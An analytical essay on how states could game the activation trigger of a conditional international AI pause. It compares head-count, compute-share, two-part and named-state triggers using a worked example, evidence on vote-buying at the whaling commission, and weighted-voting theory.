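# How states could manipulate the trigger of a conditional AI pause, and which trigger designs resist it

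## What a conditional pause trigger is and who gains by manipulating it

A conditional AI pause is an agreement among states to stop developing more capable AI systems once enough states have joined. The trigger is the clause that defines "enough". It could require forty states, states that together hold 90% of the world's AI chips, or both. Until the signatories meet the trigger, they can keep training models as before. Activation is the moment they meet it, when the pause binds all of them at once. The pause does not bind holdouts, the states that have not joined.

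Joining means formally consenting to be bound. In most treaties this requires ratification, often with a vote in parliament, and a signature alone does not count toward the trigger. Treaty lawyers call this kind of clause an entry-into-force provision, and nearly every multilateral treaty has one. If drafters leave it out, the default under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is that the treaty starts only once every negotiating state has consented. The exact date matters more for AI than in many other fields because the order of the leading developers can change within months. A state could therefore gain by shifting the date or by getting activation declared on false figures.

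### Why states offer to pause only if others do

Suppose two rival states would both like AI development to slow down, and they rank the outcomes the same way. Each would most like to continue while the other pauses, then for both to pause, then for both to race ahead, and would least like to pause alone. Continuing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both continue and get their third choice, although pausing together would have given them their second. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

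Estimates of what a lone pause would achieve help explain the ranking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. Those are rough guesses from 2025, but the same worry about being overtaken shapes policy. President Trump rejected calls for a pause because he said restrictions would give China an edge, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side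 is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

Under a conditional offer, each state instead chooses whether to sign, and both continue if either refuses, so no signatory can end up pausing alone. If the rival refuses, a state that signs is no worse off than if it had refused too. If the rival also signs, the state gets its second-best outcome.

That reasoning holds only if the count is accurate and the states counted actually pause. It also weakens when there are more than two states and the threshold is below 100%, because some state can then get its first choice, a pause that binds only the others.

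### Triggers that depend on danger

The participation trigger discussed here depends on who has joined. Several other proposals make a pause depend on how dangerous AI has become. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would require rigorous oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. An international network of AI Safety Institutes (bodies that test AI models) could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes an earlier scheme for companies, in which tests for dangerous capabilities set off the pause. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that labs should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

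To distort a danger trigger, a state would have to influence test results or the argument over what they mean. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, which leaves room for such influence. A state trying to distort a participation trigger would instead target the membership list and the inventory of chips.

The term "compute threshold" can be confusing because the two kinds of proposal use it differently. In a danger trigger, it usually refers to the number of arithmetical operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train one model. The international proposals in the review by Scholefield and colleagues set this threshold at values from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. In a participation trigger, the term refers to the chips that whole countries hold.

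A treaty with a danger trigger still needs a participation trigger. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have to be in force before any institute could order a halt under it, and its drafters would have to decide how many states must join for it to take effect.

### What is on the table in 2026

Most conditional offers so far have come from companies. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected it would slow down or pause if developers had systems for checking on one another and others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They wrote that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that it has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". They left all three open. Applying the phrase "at or near the frontier" would also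 require a list of names or a measurement. The following week, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, released a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) covered it the next day, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprinted the text. The signers say that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Because they ask for preparation rather than an immediate pause, they did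 not need to settle on a trigger. One signer, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said the US and China would be enough to begin with.

The public position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a pause has shifted. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, proposed three steps: placing evaluators in each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing does not mean halting training. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On December 6 he wrote that the US industry should not pause unilaterally but that a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China" would be right. He put the chances of such a pause at "very low" and thought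 a slowdown without a pact more realistic, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). The November and December positions can be reconciled, since a pause that binds China would address his concern about authoritarian states building powerful AI first.

On December 8, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded without accepting or rejecting the offer. She called for a global governance framework "based on broad consensus", as quoted by The News International. If the two sides ever negotiated a trigger, they might start from different positions, because Amodei's condition names one country and "broad consensus" suggests involving many. However, one answer at a press briefing is thin evidence of a negotiating position.

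The nearest thing to a treaty text is a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Under the draft, the US and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which would decide by unanimous consensus and could add members later. Signatories could not train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. They would also have to move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into facilities where a Coalition Technical Body could check their use. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join, and the draft includes measures against those that refuse. A signatory would have to give twelve months' notice to leave.

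As MIRI's *Summary* describes them, none of the draft's fifteen articles makes the obligations depend on a number of states or a share of compute. MIRI frames the text as a bilateral agreement that others join later, so the condition is in effect that the US and China both join.

None of these proposals specifies a compute-share trigger, alone or combined with a head count. Anyone drafting one has no example to follow in the field of AI. Any judgement of how well it would resist manipulation has to rest on worked cases and on the record of other treaties that used head counts, shares or lists of names.

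### Compute, the four trigger types and the covered share

AI compute is the processing capacity of specialised AI chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly equivalent to a well-funded university lab's cluster. MIRI's draft requires monitoring of clusters with more capacity than sixteen H100s.

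Compute is an attractive basis for a trigger because frontier development takes thousands of AI chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. It is far harder to observe how a state uses its chips than how many it has. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, warn that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos. A compute share therefore measures what a state could do if it chose, which other states might reasonably want to know before restricting their own development.

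Drafters can choose among four types of trigger. A head-count trigger starts the pause when a set number of states has joined, however much compute they own. A compute-share trigger starts it when the signatories together hold a set share of the world's AI compute. A two-part trigger requires both the number and the share. A named-state trigger starts the pause only when every state on a list has joined. To check a head-count or named-state trigger, the official who keeps the treaty's records only has to count the documents states file to join, but checking a compute-share or two-part trigger requires an inventory of the world's chips.

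The share in question is the covered share, S:

S = P / (P + N)

P is the signatories' compute and N is the holdouts' compute. If the signatories hold 45 million H100-equivalents and the holdouts hold 5 million, the signatories' share of the total, S, is 45/50, or 90%.

With a bar of 90%, the condition S ≥ 0.9 is the same as P ≥ 9N, so each extra unit of compute in a holdout state offsets nine units among the signatories. N is also the worse-documented of the two numbers, because a state that has not joined doesn't have to declare its compute. Signatories can agree to inspect each other, but for the rest of the world they depend on trade records, intelligence and whatever the holdouts choose to publish.

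### The worked example

Suppose that 64 states hold all the world's AI compute, which totals 100 units. State A has 70 units, B has 12, C has 8, D has 4, and the other 60 states have 0.1 each, or 6 in total. The numbers are fictional, and the size of a unit doesn't affect the results. Under the treaty's two-part trigger, the pause begins when at least 40 states have joined and signatories hold at least 90% of the compute.

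| State | Compute (units) | Covered share if every other state joins | Can it block activation alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30% | Yes |
| B | 12 | 88% | Yes |
| C | 8 | 92% | No |
| D | 4 | 96% | No |
| Any one small state | 0.1 | 99.9% | No |

A and B can each prevent the pause by staying out, because the trigger requires a 90% share and each of them holds more than 10%. Neither C nor D can prevent it alone, but they can together, because they hold 12 units between them and the share can't exceed 88% without them.

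The quickest honest way to activate the pause is for A, B and C to join, because their 90 units exactly meet the compute requirement. Another 37 states must join to meet the head count, and these can be D and small states. If C stays out, A, B and D have only 86 units, so 40 small states must join to bring the total to 90, which makes 43 states in all. Each small state adds very little compute, but together they are then needed to meet the compute requirement as well as the head count.

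### Three motives

A state may want the pause to begin while it stays outside. Favaro and Clark write that whoever secretly continues while others pause could inherit the lead, and the same applies to a state that openly abstains. C could do this without any manipulation. If every other state joins, the covered share is 92%, the pause takes effect, and C keeps training with its 8 units while the others pause. D could do the same, with a covered share of 96%. But the pause won't take effect if both stay out, so each has reason to wait for the other to join first, and if both wait, nobody pauses.

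B's case should worry a drafter more, because B is second in the world and so best placed to overtake A during a pause. If only B stays outside, the true share is 88%, so B gets the pause it wants only if the official figure is at least two points too high.

Such an error could keep doing damage after A discovered it. If the treaty had the withdrawal clause in MIRI's draft, A could give notice once it learned that the trigger had never been met, but it would stay bound for another twelve months unless it could get the activation annulled. Twelve months is twice the lead that Scher and colleagues credited to the United States over the nearest Chinese company.

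A state may instead want to delay or prevent activation. A pause freezes the ranking of states on the day it starts, so a state that expects to rank higher next year would prefer that it start then. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. A country in that position can refuse to join, but refusal is visible and could leave the state worse off. Scher and colleagues would reward members with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and would allow economic sanctions where rewards fail. If a state ratifies and the covered share then stays at 89%, it avoids both the pause and the blame. Manipulation is most useful to states such as C and D, whose abstention alone would not prevent activation, and to a state such as B if it wants the credit for joining.

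Finally, a state may join, let the pause begin and continue training with part of its compute. Its rivals are then held back while it keeps some freedom to train. If A keeps 7% of its chips out of the pause, it has 4.9 units to train with, more than D's entire stock. A small violation by the largest signatory can therefore matter more than the absence of a mid-sized state that everybody is trying to recruit. Anthropic says any verification system must prevent anyone from using a coordinated slowdown as cover to jump ahead in secret.

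The tactics open to a state correspond to these motives, though not one to one. In the table below, a token signatory is a state with almost no AI compute, so its joining increases the number of signatories but restrains nothing. Relabelling a cluster means changing which state it counts for, for instance by selling it to a foreign owner. Whether this works depends on the treaty's attribution rule, which could assign a cluster to the state where it is located, its owner's state or its user's state.

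| Tactic | Effect on the trigger | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting token signatories | Raises the head count, hardly moves the covered share | Early activation from outside |
| Overstating signatories' compute or understating holdouts' | Raises the covered share | Early activation from outside |
| Understating signatories' compute or overstating holdouts' | Lowers the covered share | Delay; chips that a signatory leaves undeclared may also escape the pause later |
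| Moving or relabelling clusters before the count | Raises the covered share if they pass to a signatory, lowers it if they pass to a holdout | Early activation in the first case, delay or escape in the second |
| Moving clusters to a holdout after activation | None, unless the trigger is a continuing condition that signatories must go on meeting | Escape; under a continuing condition, also ending the pause |

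Some entries in the first column can occur without bad faith. A small state may join for the benefits or out of conviction, and a company may move a cluster for cheaper electricity. These moves affect the count in the same way as deliberate manipulation, so a clause that applies only when intent is proven would miss much of the problem.

States can also falsify figures in either direction, so drafters cannot solve the problem by telling the counters to err on one side. If the counters credit doubtful chips to the signatories, B can more easily get the pause declared while staying out of it. Crediting those chips to the holdouts instead would let any state that wants delay get it by creating doubt.

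## Testing a head count against token signatures

A state can't distort a head-count trigger with false compute figures, because the depositary, which keeps the treaty's records, counts only ratifications. The drawback is that a state with 0.1 units of compute counts as much as one with 70.

Suppose the drafters in the worked example drop the compute requirement and keep only the forty-state rule. Forty of the sixty small states can start the pause on their own. Together they hold 4 units, so the pause covers 4% of the world's compute, and A, B, C and D keep training.

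Such a pause restrains almost nothing, and it also spoils the conditional offer for everyone else. Once it has begun, it binds new members as soon as they join, so A would again have to choose whether to stop alone. The result is worse if A has already ratified. Thirty-nine small states then complete the count, the covered share is 73.9%, and A has to stop while B, C and D carry on with 24 units. If A's government foresees this, it will wait for B to ratify first. B has the same reason to wait for A, so the conditional offer no longer helps either of them.

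B gains most from recruiting those thirty-nine states because it is best placed to overtake A. Governments that sincerely want a pause might recruit the same states, and the depositary would see no difference. A recruiter could offer development aid, easier access to its market, or compute, such as a promised data centre or time on chips abroad. Under a head count, the access to AI infrastructure that Scher and colleagues would offer members could attract token signatures.

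The recruits give up very little by promising to stay away from the frontier. A state with a thousandth of the world's compute can't compete there, and many real states have far less than that. Joining does take a parliamentary vote and some reporting, and it could prevent a state from hosting large training clusters later. For most governments, a modest aid package would compensate for all of this.

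### Treaties that count heads

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to the Council, the convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council member states, have ratified it. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows that by October 23, 2026, 21 parties had signed and only the European Union had ratified.

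Andorra, Liechtenstein, Montenegro and San Marino have signed the convention. If these four ratified it, it would take effect, although they have fewer than a million people between them. The United States, Britain and Japan have signed too, but the clause does not require any of them to ratify. Nobody has secured the four missing ratifications in the two years since the convention opened for signature, which suggests that token ratifications don't accumulate unless somebody has a reason to seek them.

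A low ratification threshold does little harm in that convention, because a state can protect human rights without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It is much riskier in a treaty that limits training. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP that would take effect sixty days after the second ratification. Two ratifications would suit a deal between the two leading powers, but any two states could supply them. If the United States ratified first, San Marino could bring the ban into force. The United States could then leave only by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it would remain bound for six months after the declaration.

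The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the best-known treaty to meet a head count without the states that mattered most. It needed fifty ratifications, got the fiftieth in October 2020 and took effect in January 2021 without any nuclear-armed state. Critics point out that it hasn't removed any warheads. Its defenders reply that they wanted first to establish a norm that would make nuclear weapons as disreputable as landmines and put pressure on the governments and banks behind them.

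The reply is reasonable for that treaty, because its members had no nuclear weapons to give up and it never bound one nuclear power while leaving the others free. A pause that began with forty small states might establish a norm in the same way, but it couldn't assure A that B will stop when A does, which is what A wants from a conditional agreement.

### Recruitment in the whaling commission

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whale hunting, is one of the best-documented cases of states recruiting others to win a vote. Any country can join for a modest fee, and each member has one vote. According to Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, the IWC had ten members three years after it was founded in 1948, all with commercial whaling interests. Between 1976 and 1982 many more countries joined, most of them wealthy and without a whaling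 industry, and in 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling.

The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. The whaling convention requires three-quarters of the votes cast for such a decision (Dippel's article gives two-thirds), so each vote against must be matched by three in favour. With seven votes against, the moratorium needed 21 in favour, four fewer than it received.

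Both camps kept recruiting. Membership rose from 40 countries in 1991 to 70 in 2006, and the new members included landlocked Mongolia and Mali on Japan's side and landlocked Luxembourg on the other. Britain informally led the anti-whaling camp and allegedly persuaded many countries to join it, though not in exchange for aid. By 2005 the pro-whaling bloc included 25 countries that received foreign aid. In 2006 the bloc won a simple majority for a declaration criticising the commission, but it never came close to the larger majority needed to lift the moratorium.

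Critics have long accused Japan of buying these votes with aid. In The Japan Times' *The price of stalemate* (2007), Joji Morishita of Japan's Fisheries Agency rejected the accusation and noted that Japan sends aid to more than 160 countries, including many that oppose whaling. If Japan gives aid to nearly every country, giving it to allies does not prove that it bought their votes. A test of the accusation has to check whether a country's aid changes when its vote does.

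Miller and Dolsak (2007), in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, asked whether Japan rewarded countries that voted with it, and Jonathan Strand and John Tuman studied the same question for small states in Latin America and the Caribbean. Dippel re-ran both analyses, and neither set of results held up under two standard corrections, one for permanent differences between recipient countries and one for the fact that repeated observations of the same country aren't independent. Both studies also looked only at Japanese aid, with no other donor for comparison.

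Dippel added that comparison by contrasting Japan's aid with aid from France, Britain and the United States, which consistently opposed whaling. The data covered votes from 1991 to 2006 and aid to 148 countries from 1982 to 2006. Dippel counted a country as part of Japan's bloc in any year it voted with Japan on more than 75% of proposals, then tested whether its aid from Japan rose when it entered the bloc while its aid from the other three fell. Most other causes, such as a change in the country's income or its openness to the world, should move aid from all four donors in the same direction.

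Countries that voted with Japan received about $11 more per inhabitant each year from Japan, whose aid to recipients averaged only $7 per inhabitant. Their aid from each of the other three donors was $8 to $12 lower on average, depending on which other factors the calculation controlled for.

The timing helps separate reward from coincidence. Japanese aid showed no clear change before a country entered the bloc. It was about $9 per head higher one year after entry and $18 higher after two years, where it stayed. Aid from the anti-whaling donors had started to fall about three years before entry. Once Dippel allowed for that earlier decline, the apparent punishment disappeared in the full sample, although some of it remained among countries that were already members. Countries losing Western aid may have gone looking for another patron.

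These results are good evidence that Japan rewarded its recruits, but weaker evidence that the money caused countries to join, because the data don't show who approached whom or what a country would have done without the aid. The Japanese estimate also depends heavily on five Caribbean islands, which account for most of the observations that shape it, and many of the recruits joined in the last three years of the voting record.

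The United States has behaved similarly to Japan as a donor. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a working paper covering 1960 to 2015, found that US allies received more American aid when they voted with the United States in the UN Security Council.

The whaling figures also suggest roughly what recruits would cost. Dominica, one of the islands that joined Japan's bloc, has about 70,000 people, so $18 a head comes to about $1.3 million a year. Thirty-nine recruits of that size would cost about $50 million a year, roughly the price of 1,600 H100s in 2025. Few countries are as small as Dominica, and states would ask for far more when the future of AI was at stake. But even a hundred times that sum would be a small part of what the largest AI companies spend on data centres. A ratification may also be better value than a vote at the IWC, where recruits have to turn up and vote every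 year, because a ratification is public, so the buyer can check delivery, and it counts until the state withdraws.

### One state under several names

A power could also try to have its own territory or dependencies counted as several states. In 1945 the Soviet Union secured separate UN seats for two of its republics, Ukraine and Belarus, which gave it three votes in the General Assembly. Game theorists call this false-name manipulation. It always works under a head count, because each additional name adds one to the total.

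The outcome is less obvious when votes carry weights. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which a coalition wins when its combined weight reaches a quota. The paper measures power partly with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is calculated from every order in which the n players could join one at a time. In each order, the pivotal player is the one whose weight brings the total up to the quota.

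Power of a player = (number of orders in which that player is pivotal) / n!

Take three players with a weight of 2 each, and let one of them split into two players with a weight of 1 each. Whether the split pays depends on the quota:

| Quota | Splitter's power before | Combined power after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a quota of 6, everyone has to join, so the split raises the number of indispensable players from three to four, and the splitter controls two of them. With a quota of 5, the other two players need only one of the halves, so each half loses its bargaining position. Aziz and colleagues proved that splitting in two always less than doubles a player's power on this index, and can reduce that power much more severely when there are many players. Determining whether a beneficial split exists is computationally hard in general.

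Players can split into more than two parts. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) proved in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* that the large players' combined power on the same index never exceeds twice their share of the total weight. They also distinguish influence over the decision from the ability to extract payment for a vote. A split may leave influence unchanged, because the parts still vote together, but let them demand more payment.

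Splitting leaves the total weight unchanged, so B can't bring a compute-share trigger any closer by splitting its 12 units among twelve states. A split could still help B escape the pause if one part joined and the other stayed outside with some of the chips, which is a problem for the attribution rule. Weighting by compute also doesn't make power proportional to compute. With a 90% bar, A and B have exactly the same power on this index, despite holding 70 and 12 units, because the pause can't begin without both of them.

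### Clauses against token signatures

A drafter could keep the head count but exclude any state that holds less than a minimum amount of compute. In the worked example, a minimum of 0.5 units excludes all sixty small states and leaves only four that qualify, so the required number has to fall from forty to, say, three. B can then give two small states 0.4 units of chips each, lifting both over the minimum. If A has ratified, those two complete the count, and B has bound its main rival by giving away 0.8 units out of 12. With a minimum of 0.1 units, the forty-state requirement could still be met, but no state would be excluded. Either minimum also requires somebody to measure compute in small states, which removes the main convenience of a head count.

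Another option is to count a whole bloc as one party. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement have a weaker rule, under which a ratification by the European Union does not count in addition to those of its member states, so the EU and its 27 members count as 27 rather than 28. The Council of Europe's convention has so far counted the bloc once in practice, since the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists the EU and none of its members separately.

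Drafters who adopt the stricter clause have to rethink the number of states the trigger requires. If 27 of the small states in the worked example belonged to one bloc, there would be only 38 countable members, too few to ever meet a forty-state trigger. The clause would also miss informal alliances such as that of Japan and Dominica, which voted together on whaling for years without belonging to any organisation the clause would treat as a bloc.

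Adding a compute requirement to the head count works much better. All sixty small states together hold only 6 units, so recruiting them can't bring the covered share to the required 90%. B can no longer trap A either, because the covered share can't exceed 88% while B stays out. The Ballast Water Convention has a comparable rule for shipping. It had 47 ratifications and still could not take effect because those states' fleets were too small. Token signatures alone can't defeat a compute requirement, but its protection depends on accurate compute figures.

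Under this two-part trigger, states that join to get aid do little damage. Once A, B and C have joined, another 37 small states bring the covered share to 93.7%. Some of these small states might later host clusters that others want to move, but the pause they help trigger already restrains the states it most needs to restrain.

### Paying states to stay out

The head count in a two-part trigger gives an opponent another way to block the pause. After A, B and C have joined, 61 states remain, and 37 of them must ratify to make forty. If 25 stay out, only 36 can ratify and the count stops at 39. D could block the pause by staying out itself and paying 24 small states to do the same. Those 24 hold 2.4 units in total, and the covered share could reach 93.6% without the pause beginning.

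The online appendix to Dippel models this kind of bargaining. A lobby can pay an opponent to change sides, a country to turn up and vote, or an opponent to stay at home. When the result depends on the share of votes cast, keeping an opponent at home is worth less than winning it over, and only half as much if the target is half the votes. A fixed head count removes this difference, because a state that never ratifies holds back the total as much as one that openly opposes the treaty.

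The whaling record can't show how often states pay others to stay away. Too few aid recipients left the anti-whaling bloc without joining Japan's for Dippel to measure the effect separately. Such payments would also be hard to prove, since governments have many ordinary reasons for not ratifying a treaty.

D needs only 24 states, while a recruiter needs 37, but D has to keep its states out for as long as it wants the delay. Any of them could take D's money for a few years and then ratify. Supporters of the pause need each state to ratify only once before activation, provided nobody withdraws. They could also outbid D, which would give small states good reason to hold out for more from both sides.

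Drafters can make blocking harder by lowering the number. With 64 states in the world, it takes 65 minus the required number to block:

| States required | Further states needed after A, B and C join | Absences that block the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 55 |
| 20 | 17 | 45 |
| 40 | 37 | 25 |
| 50 | 47 | 15 |

If the trigger depended only on a head count, a requirement of ten signatories would encourage states to recruit token ones. If the trigger also includes a 90% compute requirement, ten is safer than a higher number, because the compute requirement already prevents a token pause and a smaller count is much harder to block.

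The best reason to keep a head count is that states without chips still have a stake in the decision. They share the risks of advanced AI, and a pause would delay whatever benefits they hope to gain from it. A compute share alone gives them almost no say, because if A, B and C join, the pause begins whatever the other 61 states think. Small states have objected to such arrangements for centuries. Gafni and colleagues quote Luther Martin of Maryland, who argued during the framing of the US Constitution that allocating delegates in proportion to population would give the large states more than proportionate power.

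There is also a practical argument for a head count. A pause that only three governments have accepted may look like a cartel to everyone else, and the states outside it would have less reason to refuse chips or developers moved abroad to escape it. Requiring ten or twenty states to accept would not guarantee broad support, but the leading powers would have to seek some.

Dippel suggests a different safeguard against bought votes: a double majority like the one in the EU's Treaty of Lisbon, which requires both a number of countries and a share of the population. Adding population to a pause trigger would give more weight to large countries with few chips. It would also make recruiting tiny states nearly worthless, since thirty-nine states with Dominica's population would have under three million people altogether. But the smallest states would lose most of their influence, while India and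 China would each control more than a sixth of the population count.

Drafters could instead give small states influence after activation, for example through votes on when to lift the pause or how to share access to AI. Those votes couldn't start a token pause or prevent a real one. They could still attract buyers, as the votes at the whaling commission did.

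## Testing a compute share against understated and overstated figures

A compute requirement keeps token signatories from starting the pause, but it makes the start depend on two estimates, P for the signatories' compute and N for the holdouts'. Each estimate can be too high or too low, so there are four kinds of false report.

| False report | Official covered share | Pause comes | Who might want it |
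|---|---|---|---|
| A holdout understates itself | Too high | Too early | The holdout, which keeps training while others stop |
| A signatory understates itself | Too low | Too late or never | A signatory that wants delay, or wants to keep chips out of the pause |
| A signatory overstates itself | Too high | Too early | A leading signatory that wants to freeze the ranking |
| Anyone overstates a holdout | Too low | Too late or never | A signatory that wants delay without blame, or a holdout that wants to look indispensable |

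A holdout can understate its compute without publishing any figure. It has no duty to report, so the official estimate includes only the chips that other states can find, and every chip they miss lowers N. If B wants the pause to bind A while B carries on, B can start by reporting nothing.

A signatory often has a better reason to understate its compute than delaying the start of the pause, because undeclared chips may escape the pause altogether. If A, B, C and 37 small states have joined, A can leave 4.9 of its 70 units undeclared and the official share falls only from 93.7% to 93.4%, so the pause still starts on time.

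A signatory's motive for overstating its compute is less obvious. The leader might want the pause to begin while it is ahead, and reporting chips it doesn't have would help trigger the pause. But once the pause begins, inspectors will ask to see those chips, and under MIRI's draft the state would have to move them into monitored facilities.

Overstating a holdout's compute can benefit both the holdout and the state that overstates it. A signatory that regrets ratifying could publish an inflated intelligence estimate of D's compute, and D might not object. If every other state has joined, D's true 4 units leave the covered share at 96%, so the pause can start without D. If others believe D has 10.7 units, the pause can't start until D joins, and D can demand something in return for joining.

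### Why one unit outside counts for nine inside

These false reports differ greatly in how much they achieve per unit. At a 90% bar, the trigger's condition reduces to P ≥ 9N. For any required share T, the same rearrangement gives

P ≥ [T / (1 − T)] × N

If a holdout hides x units of compute, the compute that signatories need falls by T/(1 − T) times x. Signatories would have to invent that many units to get the same result by overstating their own compute. The multiplier is 9 at a 90% bar, 2 at two thirds and about 1.2 at 55%. It also applies to blocking the trigger, where adding one unit to the estimate of holdouts' compute has the same effect as signatories hiding T/(1 − T) units of their own.

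If every state except B joins, the signatories' true share is 88%. For their 88 units to make up 90% of the total, B can appear to have at most 88/9, or 9.78, units, so it can cause a false start by hiding 2.22 of its 12. If the estimate of B is correct, the signatories need nine times 12, or 108, units to reach 90%. They would have to invent 20, which is as much as B and C actually own together.

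In the opposite case, A, B, C and 37 small states join. They hold 93.7 units, and D and the remaining 23 small states hold 6.3. The official share drops below 90% only if the estimate for the holdouts exceeds 93.7/9, or 10.41 units, so someone who wants to prevent activation must inflate that estimate by just over 4.11 units. Signatories would have to hide 37 units of their own to have the same effect, which is more than half of A's total.

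The multiplier compares units, and it nearly disappears when the amounts are expressed as percentages of each group's total, because the share depends only on the ratio of P to N. B's 2.22 units are 18.5% of the holdouts' total, and the 20 invented units would be 22.7% of the signatories'. If investigators could measure every state's compute with the same percentage error, they would have no special reason to worry about holdouts.

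Inspectors can't check holdouts' figures, because holdouts haven't agreed to inspections, and the treaty doesn't require them to report any figures. Yet holdouts' figures need the closest checking, because a hidden cluster distorts a small total proportionally more than a large one. Two hidden units are a sixth of B's stock but only a thirty-fifth of A's.

### How much hiding that would take

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the world's AI compute above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If the 100 units in the worked example represented 15 million H100-equivalents, each unit would be 150,000. B would have to hide about 333,000 H100-equivalents, and the signatories would have to report 3 million that did not exist.

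A determined state might manage the smaller number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them. With active concealment, it can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. B would then need at least four sites at the top of that range, or 34 at the bottom. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 AI chips, provided it had the chips. B would need 67 such clusters, assuming chips like the H100, and the discovery of one could lead investigators to look for the rest.

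B's task gets harder as the world's stock of compute grows. If the stock were twice the January total, B would have to hide 667,000 H100-equivalents, but the largest site it could conceal might be no bigger than before.

A signatory can overstate a holdout's compute even if the holdout has no hidden chips. Blocking activation in the example takes an extra 4.11 units, or about 617,000 H100-equivalents, and the claim only has to be plausible. Nobody can rule out a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a signatory that wants delay could allege seven of them. The holdout couldn't easily disprove the claim, even if it wanted to, without inviting inspectors in.

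### Raising the bar

A high bar limits how much compute can remain outside when the pause begins. At 90% the holdouts can have at most a tenth of the total, and at two thirds they can have up to a third. Drafters can't raise this protection without also raising the multiplier, because the less compute the trigger allows outside, the more each unit outside counts.

Which bar is easier to cheat depends on both the multiplier and the distance to the bar, since both change from one bar to the other. In the table below, B is the only holdout in the third column and D is the only holdout in the fourth.

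| Bar | Units inside that equal one unit outside | Units B must hide to start the pause | Units to add to D's 4 to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | None | 74.5 |
| Two thirds | 2 | None | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.22 | 6.67 |
| 95% | 19 | 7.37 | 1.05 |

The two lowest thresholds appear safe from false figures only because B has no need to falsify anything. At two thirds, A and 39 small states can start the pause on their own, which traps A just as counting states alone would.

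At 95%, B would have to hide more than half its chips to cause a false start. But blocking a pause becomes very easy. Adding 1.05 units to the estimate for D, the equivalent of two suspected sites at the January scale, can keep 63 willing states from pausing. Raising the bar from 90% to 95% makes a false start less likely and a false delay more likely. A government that fears being stopped while a rival continues should prefer the higher bar, and someone who fears that no pause will ever begin should prefer the lower one.

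Drafters who want a compute share to guarantee China's participation already face this choice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the treaty assigned chips to their owners' states, all the other states together could reach nearly 95% without China. A 90% trigger would then start a pause that didn't bind China. The drafters would have to set the trigger at about 95% to let China block it, and at that level a single concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.7% of the world's total, could decide whether the pause starts.

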